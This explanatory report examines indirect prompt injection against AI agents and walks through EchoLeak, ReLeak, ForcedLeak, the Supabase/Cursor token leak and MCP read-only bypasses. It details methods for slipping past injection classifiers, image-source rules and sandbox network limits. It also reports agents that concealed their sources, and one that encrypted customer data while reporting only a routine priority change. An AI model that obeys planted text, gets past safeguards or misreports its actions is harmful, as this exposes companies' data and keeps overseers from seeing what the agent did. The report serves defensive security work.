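# How text read by an AI agent can lead to the compromise of company infrastructure

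## How text an agent reads can reach company systems

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with software that lets it call tools and act on the results. A tool is any function the software offers the model, such as a database query, a shell command or an email sender. A chatbot without tools can do little more than produce bad text, but an agent can change records, send messages and start programs. Companies have connected agents to mailboxes, ticket queues, code repositories, databases and cloud accounts because a lot of useful work is done in those systems.

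People outside the company write much of what such an agent reads, including customer tickets, emails from strangers, and web pages, which anybody can publish. Text that the agent reads while working, and that its user did not write as an instruction, is called retrieved content. An attacker can plant instructions in this content so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user or operator. This is called indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the person typing to the model. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces indirect prompt injection back to February 2023, when Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and others used web pages containing planted instructions to make Microsoft's Bing Chat leak data.

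### One request through a support agent

An imaginary software company runs an agent on its customer tickets. The agent can read the tickets, query the customer database, propose changes to the company's code and use a cloud role. A cloud role is a set of permissions in the company's cloud account that a program can take on for a while by getting temporary keys. Some of the agent's connections may run over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. The program that offers the tools is called an MCP server.

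A support engineer asks an AI agent to look at a ticket in which a customer reports that exports fail, and to fix the problem if possible. Roughly the following then happens.

1. The software around the model assembles the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the engineer's request into one block of text. This block is the context window, and the model works from nothing else except what it learned in training.
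2. The model produces a short piece of text in an agreed format, asking for the ticket. The software recognises a tool call and sends it to the ticket system, along with an access token that belongs to the agent.
3. The ticket comes back and the software appends it to the context window. Here retrieved content enters. The customer's sentences now sit in the same stretch of text as the company's instructions.
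4. Continuing from all of that, the model asks for a database query to look up the customer's export settings. The software runs the query under a service identity, meaning an account that belongs to software and has its own permissions. The rows that come back go into the context window as well.
5. The model asks for the error logs, and the cloud provider releases them to the agent's cloud role.
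6. The model writes a fix. The software opens a pull request (a proposed code change that waits for review) with the agent's repository token, and posts a reply on the ticket.

The customer never has a password, key or token for any of these systems. The engineer may not have one for the database either. Each system checks the agent's account and grants access. The database query contains no record of which sentence in the context window led to it.

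Suppose the customer is an attacker who submits a ticket through the public form, with a paragraph asking the agent to look up other customers' records and include them in the reply. If the model follows the request, the query in step 4 changes and everything else runs as designed. The attack requires no stolen password and no software bug in the usual sense. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes this as harm that comes from combining authorised actions, none of which is harmful on its own.

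### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In a SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, a carelessly written program pastes it into its own query, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command.

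The UK government's cyber-security agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has warned against taking the comparison with SQL injection any further. In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors, argued that the comparison leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. A database engine treats commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and at that level there is no distinction between commands and data. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. The model receives the system's instruction and the candidate's CV as one text, so a hidden instruction in the CV to approve the candidate is just more text to continue from. He concludes that prompt injection "may never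 be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

Developers use role tags to mark which parts of a model's input come from the operator, the user, the model's own earlier output or a tool. Training is supposed to teach the model to use tool output as information without obeying it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models' internal representations of text reflect these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each tag and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then applied it to text whose style and tag disagreed. In one model, text phrased like a user's request but tagged as tool output registered as 88% user and 9% tool, which means the style had mostly overridden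 the tag.

The measured confusion predicts which attacks work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found a success rate of 2% in the group with the least confusion and 70% in the group with the most. There is also some evidence that style is a cause of this success. They took attack texts that imitated a trusted source and had them reworded to keep the argument but drop the imitated style. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

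Agents do not obey everything they read. In a separate test by the same researchers, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden, plainly worded command to send away a file of secrets. The command succeeded 0–2% of the time with most models and 26% of the time with one small open model. When the text imitated a trusted source, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. The models tested, such as the GPT-5 family, date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the paper distinguishes between a model that resists because it perceives that a text comes from a tool and one that resists because it recognises a familiar attack from its training. Recognising familiar attacks gives little protection against new wording, and the paper argues that current defences rely on it.

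### The confused deputy

Security engineers described the support agent's problem long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write files in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

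The compiler was a deputy with two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, and it had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy adds that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when the operators granted the compiler its extra permission. An agent can become unsafe in the same way. A program that only summarises tickets is fairly harmless until someone gives it a database account and a cloud role.

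Hardy's remedy was to replace bare file names with capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user's output could then go only where the user was allowed to write. This remedy is harder to apply inside a language model. The compiler had one file name built in and got the other from the user, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each, but a model receives all its text in one stream. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker effectively has direct access to the agent's tools. Action gateways, separate services that hold an agent's credentials and check each action, are a present-day attempt to control a deputy from outside.

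He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the support agent could see only the customer's account while that customer's ticket was in its context window. The planted paragraph would then achieve very little. But the agent would also be unable to read internal logs or propose a code change, which is a good part of why the company wanted it, so the rule is hard to follow in practice.

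Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and traced every attack on the layer where agents run tools to one cause, which Chu calls "principal trust inversion". Chu classified the attacks alone, so the claim that they all share one cause deserves some caution, though it agrees with what Hardy and the NCSC describe. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls in August 2026. In a post of 7 September, the NCSC said that an attacker who exploits an agent could gain the same data, services and privileges that the agent legitimately held, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. In joint guidance with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and four other national agencies, the NCSC also suggested that organisations consider other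 ways of handling repetitive tasks, since these may carry less risk than an agent.

### Three conditions for data theft

A quick test for the risk of data theft is whether an agent has all three capabilities that Willison (2025) names in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and a way to communicate with the outside. The untrusted content can carry an attacker's instructions, which can make the agent send the private data to the attacker.

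The support agent meets all three conditions. It reads untrusted tickets, has access to a private database, and can send data out in its replies to customers. It can probably send data out in other ways too, because any tool that can load a web address can transmit stolen data inside the address. Willison gives a similar example, the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service. That server could read public issues that anyone may file, read private repositories, and open pull requests that others can see, so a single connection met all three conditions. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, followed the same pattern, starting from an email.

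Willison observes that vendors have usually fixed prompt injection flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave, which leaves the injection itself possible. Companies that combine tools from different sources also have to protect themselves, because no single vendor controls the combination.

Willison's test covers only theft, so an agent that doesn't meet its conditions can still do a great deal of harm. An attacker who wants to delete rows from a table or add a flaw to the company's product needs only untrusted content and a tool that can write, not a way to send data out. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this by planting text in a GitHub issue that got the Copilot coding assistant to insert a backdoor into a software project.

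### The seven-stage model

Security people often analyze attacks with several steps using a "kill chain", a model that divides an intrusion into ordered stages so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues adapt this model to agents and other applications built on language models. They call the malicious text "promptware", meaning malware in the form of a prompt, and trace it through seven stages. The last column of the table below is a tally of the 36 studies and incidents they reviewed.

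| Stage | What happens | Does an attack need it? | Cases of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | Yes | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its refusals | Not if the model would do the requested thing anyway | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text has the model look for data, tools and services within reach | No | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives and comes back in later sessions | Only for command and control | 17 |
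| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | No | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or devices | No | 11 |
| Action on objective | Theft, fraud, sabotage or code execution | Yes, this is the point of the attack | 36 |

"Privilege escalation" is the term most likely to mislead. In ordinary security work it means gaining system rights, say by turning a normal account into an administrator's. Brodt and colleagues use it for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something it was trained or instructed by its operator to refuse. Jailbreaking the support agent doesn't change its database account's permissions. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a companion essay by the same four people (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), adds to the confusion by likening this stage to a jump from standard user to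 administrator. For a company's infrastructure, the more important fact is that the agent had the rights all along. It may not refuse a planted request that looks like routine support work, in which case the attacker doesn't need to jailbreak it.

In a conventional intrusion, the attacker studies the target before breaking in. In a prompt injection attack, this reconnaissance can happen after the model reads the injected text, which instructs it to list what it can access. Most attackers skip this step because they design the text for a particular product and already know which tools it has.

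Malicious text can persist in a weaker or a stronger form. In the weaker form, it stays in a document, an email or, for the support agent, an old ticket, and acts again whenever a search retrieves it. In the stronger form, it enters the application's long-term memory, and the software adds it to every later conversation. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes specialists who count support tickets among the risky inputs and say that so far mainly researchers have demonstrated the technique. Persistence also makes command and control possible. In the October 2024 demonstration called ZombAI, the researcher Johann Rehberger planted a memory in ChatGPT that made it check a GitHub page for new orders, so he could change what the attack did long after the first contact.

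The August 2025 paper *Invitation Is All You Need* demonstrates an attack that began with instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the title entered the context window (initial access) and caused the model to take on a task outside its normal bounds (privilege escalation). The invitation stayed in the calendar, where the assistant could read it again (persistence). When the user next replied politely, the assistant opened the Zoom app (lateral movement), which streamed video of the user (action on objective). The attack worked with these five stages, without reconnaissance or command and control.

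### How much the 36 cases establish

The paper's main finding is the number of attacks with four or more stages, which it gives as at least 21 in the abstract but at least fifteen in the introduction. A row-by-row count of its table of cases gives 22, of which thirteen have four stages, nine have five, and none have six or seven. The introduction's figure probably covers only 2025 and January 2026, which account for fifteen cases.

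Even the total of 22 depends on a generous reading. The table counts privilege escalation in three cases, including EchoLeak, because the product automatically ran a tool or mixed in retrieved content. That is a design weakness, and it is hard to see what refusal the attacker overcame. Without the privilege escalation stage in those three cases, the total is 19.

Brodt and colleagues also report that attacks have grown longer. None of three cases reached four stages in 2023, compared with seven of twelve in 2024 and fifteen of twenty-one in the last period. The increase is plausible because products gained memory, tools and connections over those years, which gave attacks more to use. But it is weak evidence of what attackers do, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases instead of sampling, and most are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to show the longest chain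 they can build. The clearest exception is the attack on Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, somebody persuaded it to hand over about $47,000. That attack had three stages and used a direct message to the agent, with no planted document.

The review is good evidence that each stage of an attack can work against a real product, and that several can work in a row, but it provides little evidence of how often criminals try. Schneier and colleagues conclude from it that defenders should assume hostile text will get in and concentrate on stopping the attack at a later stage, advice that does not depend on how often attacks occur.

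### From planted text to a conventional intrusion

In five of the 36 cases, the objective was remote code execution, the ability to run code of one's choice on someone else's machine. This becomes possible when an agent has a terminal or a code interpreter, as coding agents generally do. In two of the five, Rehberger's demonstrations against Claude Computer Use (Anthropic's system for operating a desktop computer) and the coding agent Devin, the injected text led the agent to run ordinary malware, which then connected to a control server. After that, the malware provided lasting access and remote control without any further prompts to the model.

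Brodt and colleagues single out code execution because it can start a new kill chain, unrelated to the first, in which the agent was only the way in. They present a full follow-on intrusion of this kind as a possibility, and the two demonstrations showed only its first steps. In the support agent's case, code running on the agent's machine could request the role's temporary keys from the cloud provider and use them directly, without going through a model. Input filters and trained refusals would then offer no protection, because the attacker would no longer be sending text to the model. How far the intrusion got would depend on the role's permissions, which systems the machine can connect to, and whether anyone is watching the cloud account's logs.

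## From an email to company files: Microsoft 365 Copilot

An attacker can steal a company's files through an AI assistant that has no terminal. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. In January 2025, it could look things up for an employee and answer in a chat window, but it could not send an email by itself. That month, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could still get confidential data out of it by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws) and reported it privately to Microsoft.

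*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) draws on that disclosure to explain the same attack chain, and adds a timeline and proposed defences.

### Getting the email into the answer

Copilot answers questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When an employee asks a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, SharePoint sites (the company's internal web pages) and Teams chats for relevant passages, and puts them into the context window along with the question. Only employees can question Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, so a stranger's text and the company's internal files can end up in the same context window.

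The attacker first has to get Copilot to retrieve the email. This kind of search typically turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a point in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together. It then returns the passages whose points are nearest to the question's. A short email is a single point, so only a few questions will be near it. Ravia's solution is "RAG spraying", spreading the planted text over many points by sending many emails, or one long email that the search software will cut into chunks.

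Aim's researchers first considered repeating the same instructions with odd characters swapped in. They expected a language model to still understand the text even though its embedding would change a lot. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its garbled copy fell as low as 0.7 (identical texts score 1), lower than the score for two phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science. But they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they couldn't plan the spread of the embeddings in advance. They instead used a cruder method, an email made up of supposed guides to onboarding, HR questions, leave and other topics, with the instructions repeated under each heading. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various subjects. Ravia does not give a retrieval rate.

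EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, but the attack did require the employee to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. In Aim's demonstration video, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the victim asks about a subject that the attacker's email mentions. Somebody who uses Copilot all day will probably ask such a question sooner or later.

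### The safeguards EchoLeak passed

The planted text contained instructions for the model to take the most sensitive information in its context window and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. A server normally logs every address requested from it, so a single request would deliver the secret. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organisation directs the model to data from inside it. He compares the email to a low-privileged Unix program that uses a higher-privileged program to reach files it could not open itself, which is another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

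Microsoft had put several safeguards in the way, and the researchers needed a separate trick for each.

Microsoft ran incoming content through classifiers trained to catch what it calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA). Aim got its email past them by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Ordinary company emails often ask people to gather information and put it somewhere, so a classifier has difficulty distinguishing this kind of attack from them.

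**Link redaction.** Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, and Microsoft's software removed links to outside sites before the employee saw them. The filter recognised the common link notation, in which the address directly follows the link text, but missed an equally valid one that puts the address on a separate line further down. A link in the second notation was already enough for a working attack if the employee clicked it.

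**The browser's list of image sources.** Images remove the need for a click, since a browser fetches them as soon as it displays the page, and the same alternative notation worked for images. But Copilot's web page had a Content Security Policy, which tells the browser which domains it may load images from, and the attacker's domain was not on the list. Ravia's team searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams with no such condition. Teams shows previews of links posted in chats, and a Microsoft employee quoted by SC Media explained that a proxy service retrieves and stores the outside images for these previews. The researchers had Copilot write an image address that pointed to this proxy and contained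 the attacker's address, with the secret attached. The browser allowed the request because it went to a Microsoft domain, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server.

**Source references.** Copilot usually names the documents it used for an answer, which might have led the employee to the strange email. The email asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed this instruction. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

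### Microsoft's fix

Microsoft began fixing the flaw in April 2025 and deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Public disclosure followed on 11 June, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral mention two changes. Copilot now strips alternative-notation links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and the patches "reportedly" added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's reach in some settings. The first change removes one format that the attack relied on. The second addresses the cause, but an assistant that ignores outside email is less useful to people who deal with customers or suppliers.

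One defence Reddy and Gujral propose is to wrap outside text in markers and instruct the model never to follow commands inside them. This would probably help less than they hope, because Ye and colleagues found that models can go by a text's style rather than its tag. Reddy and Gujral's proposals to control access by the origin of data and to tighten browser rules do not depend on the model's judgement in the same way.

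The claim in both accounts that EchoLeak was a first needs narrowing. Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak* points out that the attack path had been public for almost a year, and Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products. Ravia claims that the combination of a widely used product, no click, and no narrow limit on which data could leak was new. Reddy and Gujral call it "real-world" in the sense that it worked on a real product. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it.

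### ReLeak: three more ways out

In 2025 Copilot ran on GPT-4, now an old model, so EchoLeak alone doesn't show whether better models and filters have solved the problem. Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the same research team, now called Cato AI Labs, later checked by using AI agents to generate malicious prompts and try them on Copilot. The team reported three new flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, and published them on 3 December under that name.

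All three chains began like EchoLeak, with an email that Copilot read while handling an ordinary request. Copilot refused when the email gave it a direct instruction. According to Cato's report, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), it followed the instruction when the researchers presented it as a routine business requirement that Copilot had to meet to finish the user's task. Copilot had therefore not learned to refuse instructions simply because they arrived by email. It also did not ask the employee before sending data out. TechRadar gives no success rate, so we know that the rewording can work but not how often. Its success here is consistent with the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

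The data then had to leave, and each chain used a different part of Microsoft's own infrastructure.

The first closely resembled EchoLeak. Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image, and a Microsoft service sent it to the attacker's server by fetching that address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* and Punto Informatico both identify the service as Bing. TechRadar names Teams, possibly because EchoLeak had used it. Ravia's disclosure shows that the browser's image rule was already in place when Aim attacked in 2025, although TechRadar describes it as Microsoft's response to EchoLeak. Even if Microsoft tightened the rule afterwards, it still applied only to the browser.

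In the second chain, the planted text had Copilot create a document with the stolen data inside a link and save the document to the company's online storage. A Microsoft background service that inspects stored files then visited the link, so the browser did not need to load anything. The researchers reproduced the effect with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico adds that the request could go out after the chat had ended, so an employee who noticed something odd and closed the window might not have stopped it.

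The third used Copilot's code interpreter, a closed-off environment (a sandbox) in which Copilot can run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. TechRadar reported that settings inside the sandbox directed programs to send their traffic through an intermediary, and that Copilot could be told to remove those settings, after which its code connected straight to the internet. If so, the restriction worked only for programs that followed the settings. Network isolation has to be enforced from outside the sandbox, where the code inside cannot change it.

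Each chain worked on its own, and Cato did not demonstrate all three together. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. The last two fixes came roughly three months after Cato's reports. Infosecurity Magazine calls this a prompt reaction, while Cato says Microsoft has made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products and has an interest in saying so, but the same team did get data out of the same product more than a year after EchoLeak, again starting from an email.

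Meanwhile, other researchers found more ways to get data out of Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes one, since patched, that used Copilot's preview of web-page code. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis published another, SearchLeak (Taler, 2026). That attack did require the user to click a web link, which contained the instructions for Copilot. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the browser acted on an image tag while Copilot's answer was still streaming in, and Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address. Varonis had therefore already used Bing to relay data out of Copilot before Cato reported its own chain through Bing.

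### ForcedLeak: an allowed domain that anyone could buy

Salesforce, like Microsoft, relied on a list of trusted domains. Many companies keep their customer records in Salesforce, and its Agentforce product lets them build AI agents on top of that system. In September 2025 Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce that started from a public web form. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets companies put such a form on their websites to collect enquiries from potential buyers, and each submission becomes a record in the database. The flaw affected only organisations that used Web-to-Lead together with Agentforce (Paganini, 2025, *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*).

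Noma's researchers submitted an enquiry that contained instructions. When an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent carried out both the employee's request and the planted instructions. It queried the database for information about other sales contacts and sent that information out through the address of an image (The Hacker News, 2025).

Salesforce also had a browser rule against images from untrusted sources, but its list of trusted domains still included one that had expired, as Willison explains. The researchers bought that domain for five dollars, according to a report in The Register that updategamers (2025) republished. They then owned a destination that the rule allowed, so they didn't need a relay.

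Salesforce regained control of the domain and changed its agents so that they can send output only to trusted addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4. The new control applies to the agent's output, which is better than relying on the browser, but it adds another list that someone has to keep accurate.

### Why the lists failed

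| Chain | What the employee did | What contacted the attacker's server | Why the list of allowed domains did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question | Teams link previews | Teams was on the list |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | Bing image search | Bing was on the list |
| ReLeak, images | Asked Copilot a question | Bing, in two of three reports | The browser's request went to a Microsoft service |
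| ReLeak, documents | Asked Copilot a question | Background inspection of stored files | The browser made no request |
| ReLeak, code | Asked Copilot a question | Code in Copilot's sandbox | The browser made no request |
| ForcedLeak | Asked the agent about an enquiry | The employee's browser | The attacker owned a listed domain |

A list of allowed destinations controls only the first computer that a request reaches. A company's data can still leak if a service behind a listed domain forwards requests to an address that the requester supplies. Many ordinary features do this, including link previews, image search and malware scanning. These services are confused deputies too. The Teams proxy fetched pictures for any request in the right format, and could not detect that instructions in a stranger's email had produced the address.

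The list Ravia published has 29 different entries, and eleven of them are wildcards, which cover every address under a domain. To be sure a wildcard is safe, Microsoft would have to know what every present and future service under that domain does with an address in a request. The SharePoint entry also covered other customers' sites, and an attacker can become a customer. Bing was also on the list in 2025, a year before two teams used it to get data out.

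Companies that deploy these products have little control over this. Ravia writes that, to the best of his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. A company building its own agent has more options, such as refusing to display external images and live links in answers, and blocking network access for the agent's code environment with controls outside that environment. Both measures make the agent somewhat less convenient to use, but neither depends on recognising an attack.

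### How far the chains reached

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and the damage they demonstrated was data theft. In EchoLeak, the attacker could get whatever was in Copilot's context window, meaning the chat so far, the passages retrieved for the question, and background details such as names. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the ReLeak emails could also make Copilot fetch other material that the employee had permission to read, which for a finance director is a great deal. But these chains changed no records and did not give the attacker control of any account or server. When Teams or Bing contacted the attacker, it did so as part of its normal function, and the attacker could not make it do anything else.

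Varonis lists one-time login codes among the data SearchLeak could steal, and mailboxes often contain passwords. An attacker with a password and a fresh code might get into an account with wider rights. This is an inference, as none of these demonstrations included that step.

There is little sign that criminals have used any of the Copilot flaws. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, Ravia reports, and Cato said it knew of none affected by ReLeak. Microsoft's statement is stronger because the company runs the servers and can search their logs. An outside firm would have trouble spotting an attack that sends its traffic through Microsoft's services and tells Copilot not to list the email as a source.

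Another Copilot attack reached infrastructure as well as data, but the infrastructure was Microsoft's, not the customer's. *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, a Japanese report from HeadTopics on a November 2026 press briefing, gives the security firm Rubrik's account of the attack, called ChatMate. It began when an employee uploaded a document with hidden instructions. These led Copilot to break out of its code sandbox through a flaw in the software that Microsoft's cloud uses to run containers (isolated packages of programs). The sandbox had no internet connection but the machine underneath it did, and the breakout opened a two-way channel between the attacker and the victim's Copilot. In the demonstration, the attacker typed requests to that Copilot from another screen, including one for every document that contained passwords, while the victim saw only a harmless answer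 about the uploaded file. Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in April and paid a $48,000 reward.

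## From a support ticket to the database: Supabase and SQLite

Copilot could read only what the employee using it could read, but an agent connected to a company's database may be able to read far more than the staff who normally handle its support tickets. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis showed how a customer could exploit this. Its researchers used Supabase, a service that hosts databases for app developers, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

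### Row-level security and the account it doesn't cover

Supabase runs on PostgreSQL (Postgres). Ordinary database permissions apply to whole tables, so an account can read either every ticket or none. That is too coarse for a product that keeps many customers' tickets in one table. Row-level security lets the developer write a condition that the database checks on each row when an account runs a query. If the condition is that the ticket's owner must be the logged-in customer, a customer who queries all tickets gets back only their own.

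Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes the three database accounts in the demonstration. The customer's account could only create that customer's own ticket and messages. The human support worker's account could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. The developer's Cursor agent connected through Supabase's MCP server with a third account, the "service role", which is exempt from row-level security by design. Trusted backend software sometimes needs such an account, for instance to bill every customer at the end of the month.

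Willison (2025) recounts the attack, which went roughly like this:

1. The attacker files a ticket containing a message to the Cursor agent. It asks the agent to read a table called integration_tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. The developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent queries the tickets, and the attacker's message enters its context window.
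4. The agent reads the private table. The database allows this because the query comes from the service role.
5. The agent inserts the tokens into the table of support messages, attached to the attacker's ticket.
6. The attacker opens the ticket and reads them.

Row-level security still applied to the attacker in the last step, but it let the attacker see the new message because the message was in the attacker's own ticket. The support worker could have read the same ticket without harm, since that account had no access to the tokens. The attack could only work if someone with more authority had an agent read the ticket, which makes the agent another confused deputy.

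Researchers carried out these steps in a test set-up, and their demonstration ended with the leak. An attacker would presumably go on to use the stolen tokens against any services they give access to.

### Supabase's response

On Hacker News, a member of the Supabase team complained that General Analysis had not followed the company's disclosure process, and said that Supabase was working on finer permissions for each access token. Supabase responded more fully in September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). The company wrote that no customer had been reported to have lost data through MCP and that row-level security remained "fully enforced", although the MCP server might operate at a higher privilege, as it had here.

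This is accurate, because the database enforced every rule that applied to the agent's account, but the row-level security rules did not apply to it. A company that relies on those rules to keep its customers' data separate gets no protection from them while its agent uses an exempt account.

In the post, Supabase acknowledges that its safeguards reduced the risk without removing it. It had wrapped query results in a warning telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had tested the warning on weaker models. It had also experimented with classifiers. Supabase recommends that users approve each tool call by hand, but it expects them to tire of this and warns that part of a call may be off the screen.

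Its main advice is never to connect an agent directly to the production database, which holds real customers' data. Developers should use a separate development copy or anonymised records instead. This would have defeated the attack, since the agent would have found no real tokens. But according to the same post, many people who build apps by prompting an AI have no separate copy and develop on the live database. They are also the least likely to have a security team.

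### What read-only mode removes

The attacker got the tokens because the agent could write to the ticket. Willison points out that Supabase's read-only mode would have blocked this route. According to the server's documentation in July 2026, the mode runs the agent's queries as a Postgres user without write permission and turns off the other tools that make changes. Postgres will then reject the added message even if the agent follows the instructions in the ticket.

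Read-only mode is optional, though Supabase recommends it. The connection address that its dashboard generates includes the setting, but the first configuration example in the documentation leaves it out. A developer who copies that example gets an agent that can write to the database.

Read-only mode also doesn't prevent step 4. The agent can still read the tokens into its context window, and if Cursor has another tool with outside access, such as one for web requests, the agent can send the tokens out through it. Supabase calls prompt injection the main concern even in this mode. And developers can't use read-only mode when they want an agent to change a database's structure.

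How well the restriction holds depends on what enforces it. Anthropic, which created MCP, published a reference server for Postgres that was meant to give agents read-only access. The server opened a read-only transaction before each query. A transaction is a group of statements that the database completes or undoes together, and Postgres blocks any change inside a read-only transaction. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how this failed. The server sent the agent's text to Postgres in one piece, even if it contained several statements. The first statement could end the transaction, and the rest then ran with all the rights of the server's database account.

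The fix was to use a prepared statement, a form of query that accepts only one statement at a time. A researcher had privately reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's first release. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but the flaw remained in the published packages. One of them was still being downloaded about 21,000 times a week when Datadog published its analysis that August.

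Trend Micro's researchers, who now publish as TrendAI, then combined this flaw with a planted ticket. The first case in their *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* resembles the Supabase demonstration, except that the server was supposed to be read-only. A support agent read a ticket whose instructions looked like an internal procedure. The agent then made two database calls. The first read a table of authentication tokens, and the second ended the read-only transaction and posted the tokens as a comment that the customer could see. This too was a laboratory test. The packaged version of the server they used had more than 100,000 downloads, and Docker, which distributed it, removed it after they reported the problem in January 2026.

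A database account without write permission would have blocked the second call. Datadog recommends using such an account in any case, but found that an attacker could still change the settings of a shared connection and make other users' queries fail.

Similar flaws have kept appearing. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a bulletin of 4 September, warned that crafted SQL could get past the read-only limits of Amazon's Postgres MCP server and change data. Five days later, AWS (2026) announced a worse flaw in the same server. In its default read-only mode, planted content could lead to operating-system commands on the machine running the database, if the customer managed that machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) reports that Postgres MCP Pro, another server, allowed queries to read files because its filter did not check function names in one part of a query. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-17351*,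 an initial fix to the database tool pgAdmin failed because the checking software and Postgres used different rules for where quoted text ended.

These reports describe flaws and include no claim that anyone used them in an attack. Each product relied on a program in front of the database to judge whether SQL was safe, which is reliable only if the program interprets every query exactly as the database will. Removing the permission from the account avoids that problem.

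### When the agent is supposed to write

Some agents need write access to do their job. TrendAI's second case was an agent that ran on a schedule, with nobody watching, to read new tickets and set their priority. An attacker's ticket caused it to encrypt every customer email address in the database with a passphrase the attacker had chosen. The agent used the database's own encryption functions, so there was no malware for a scanner to find. It then set the ticket's priority and reported only that. It didn't mention the encryption partly because the researchers' standing instructions told it not to explain database operations.

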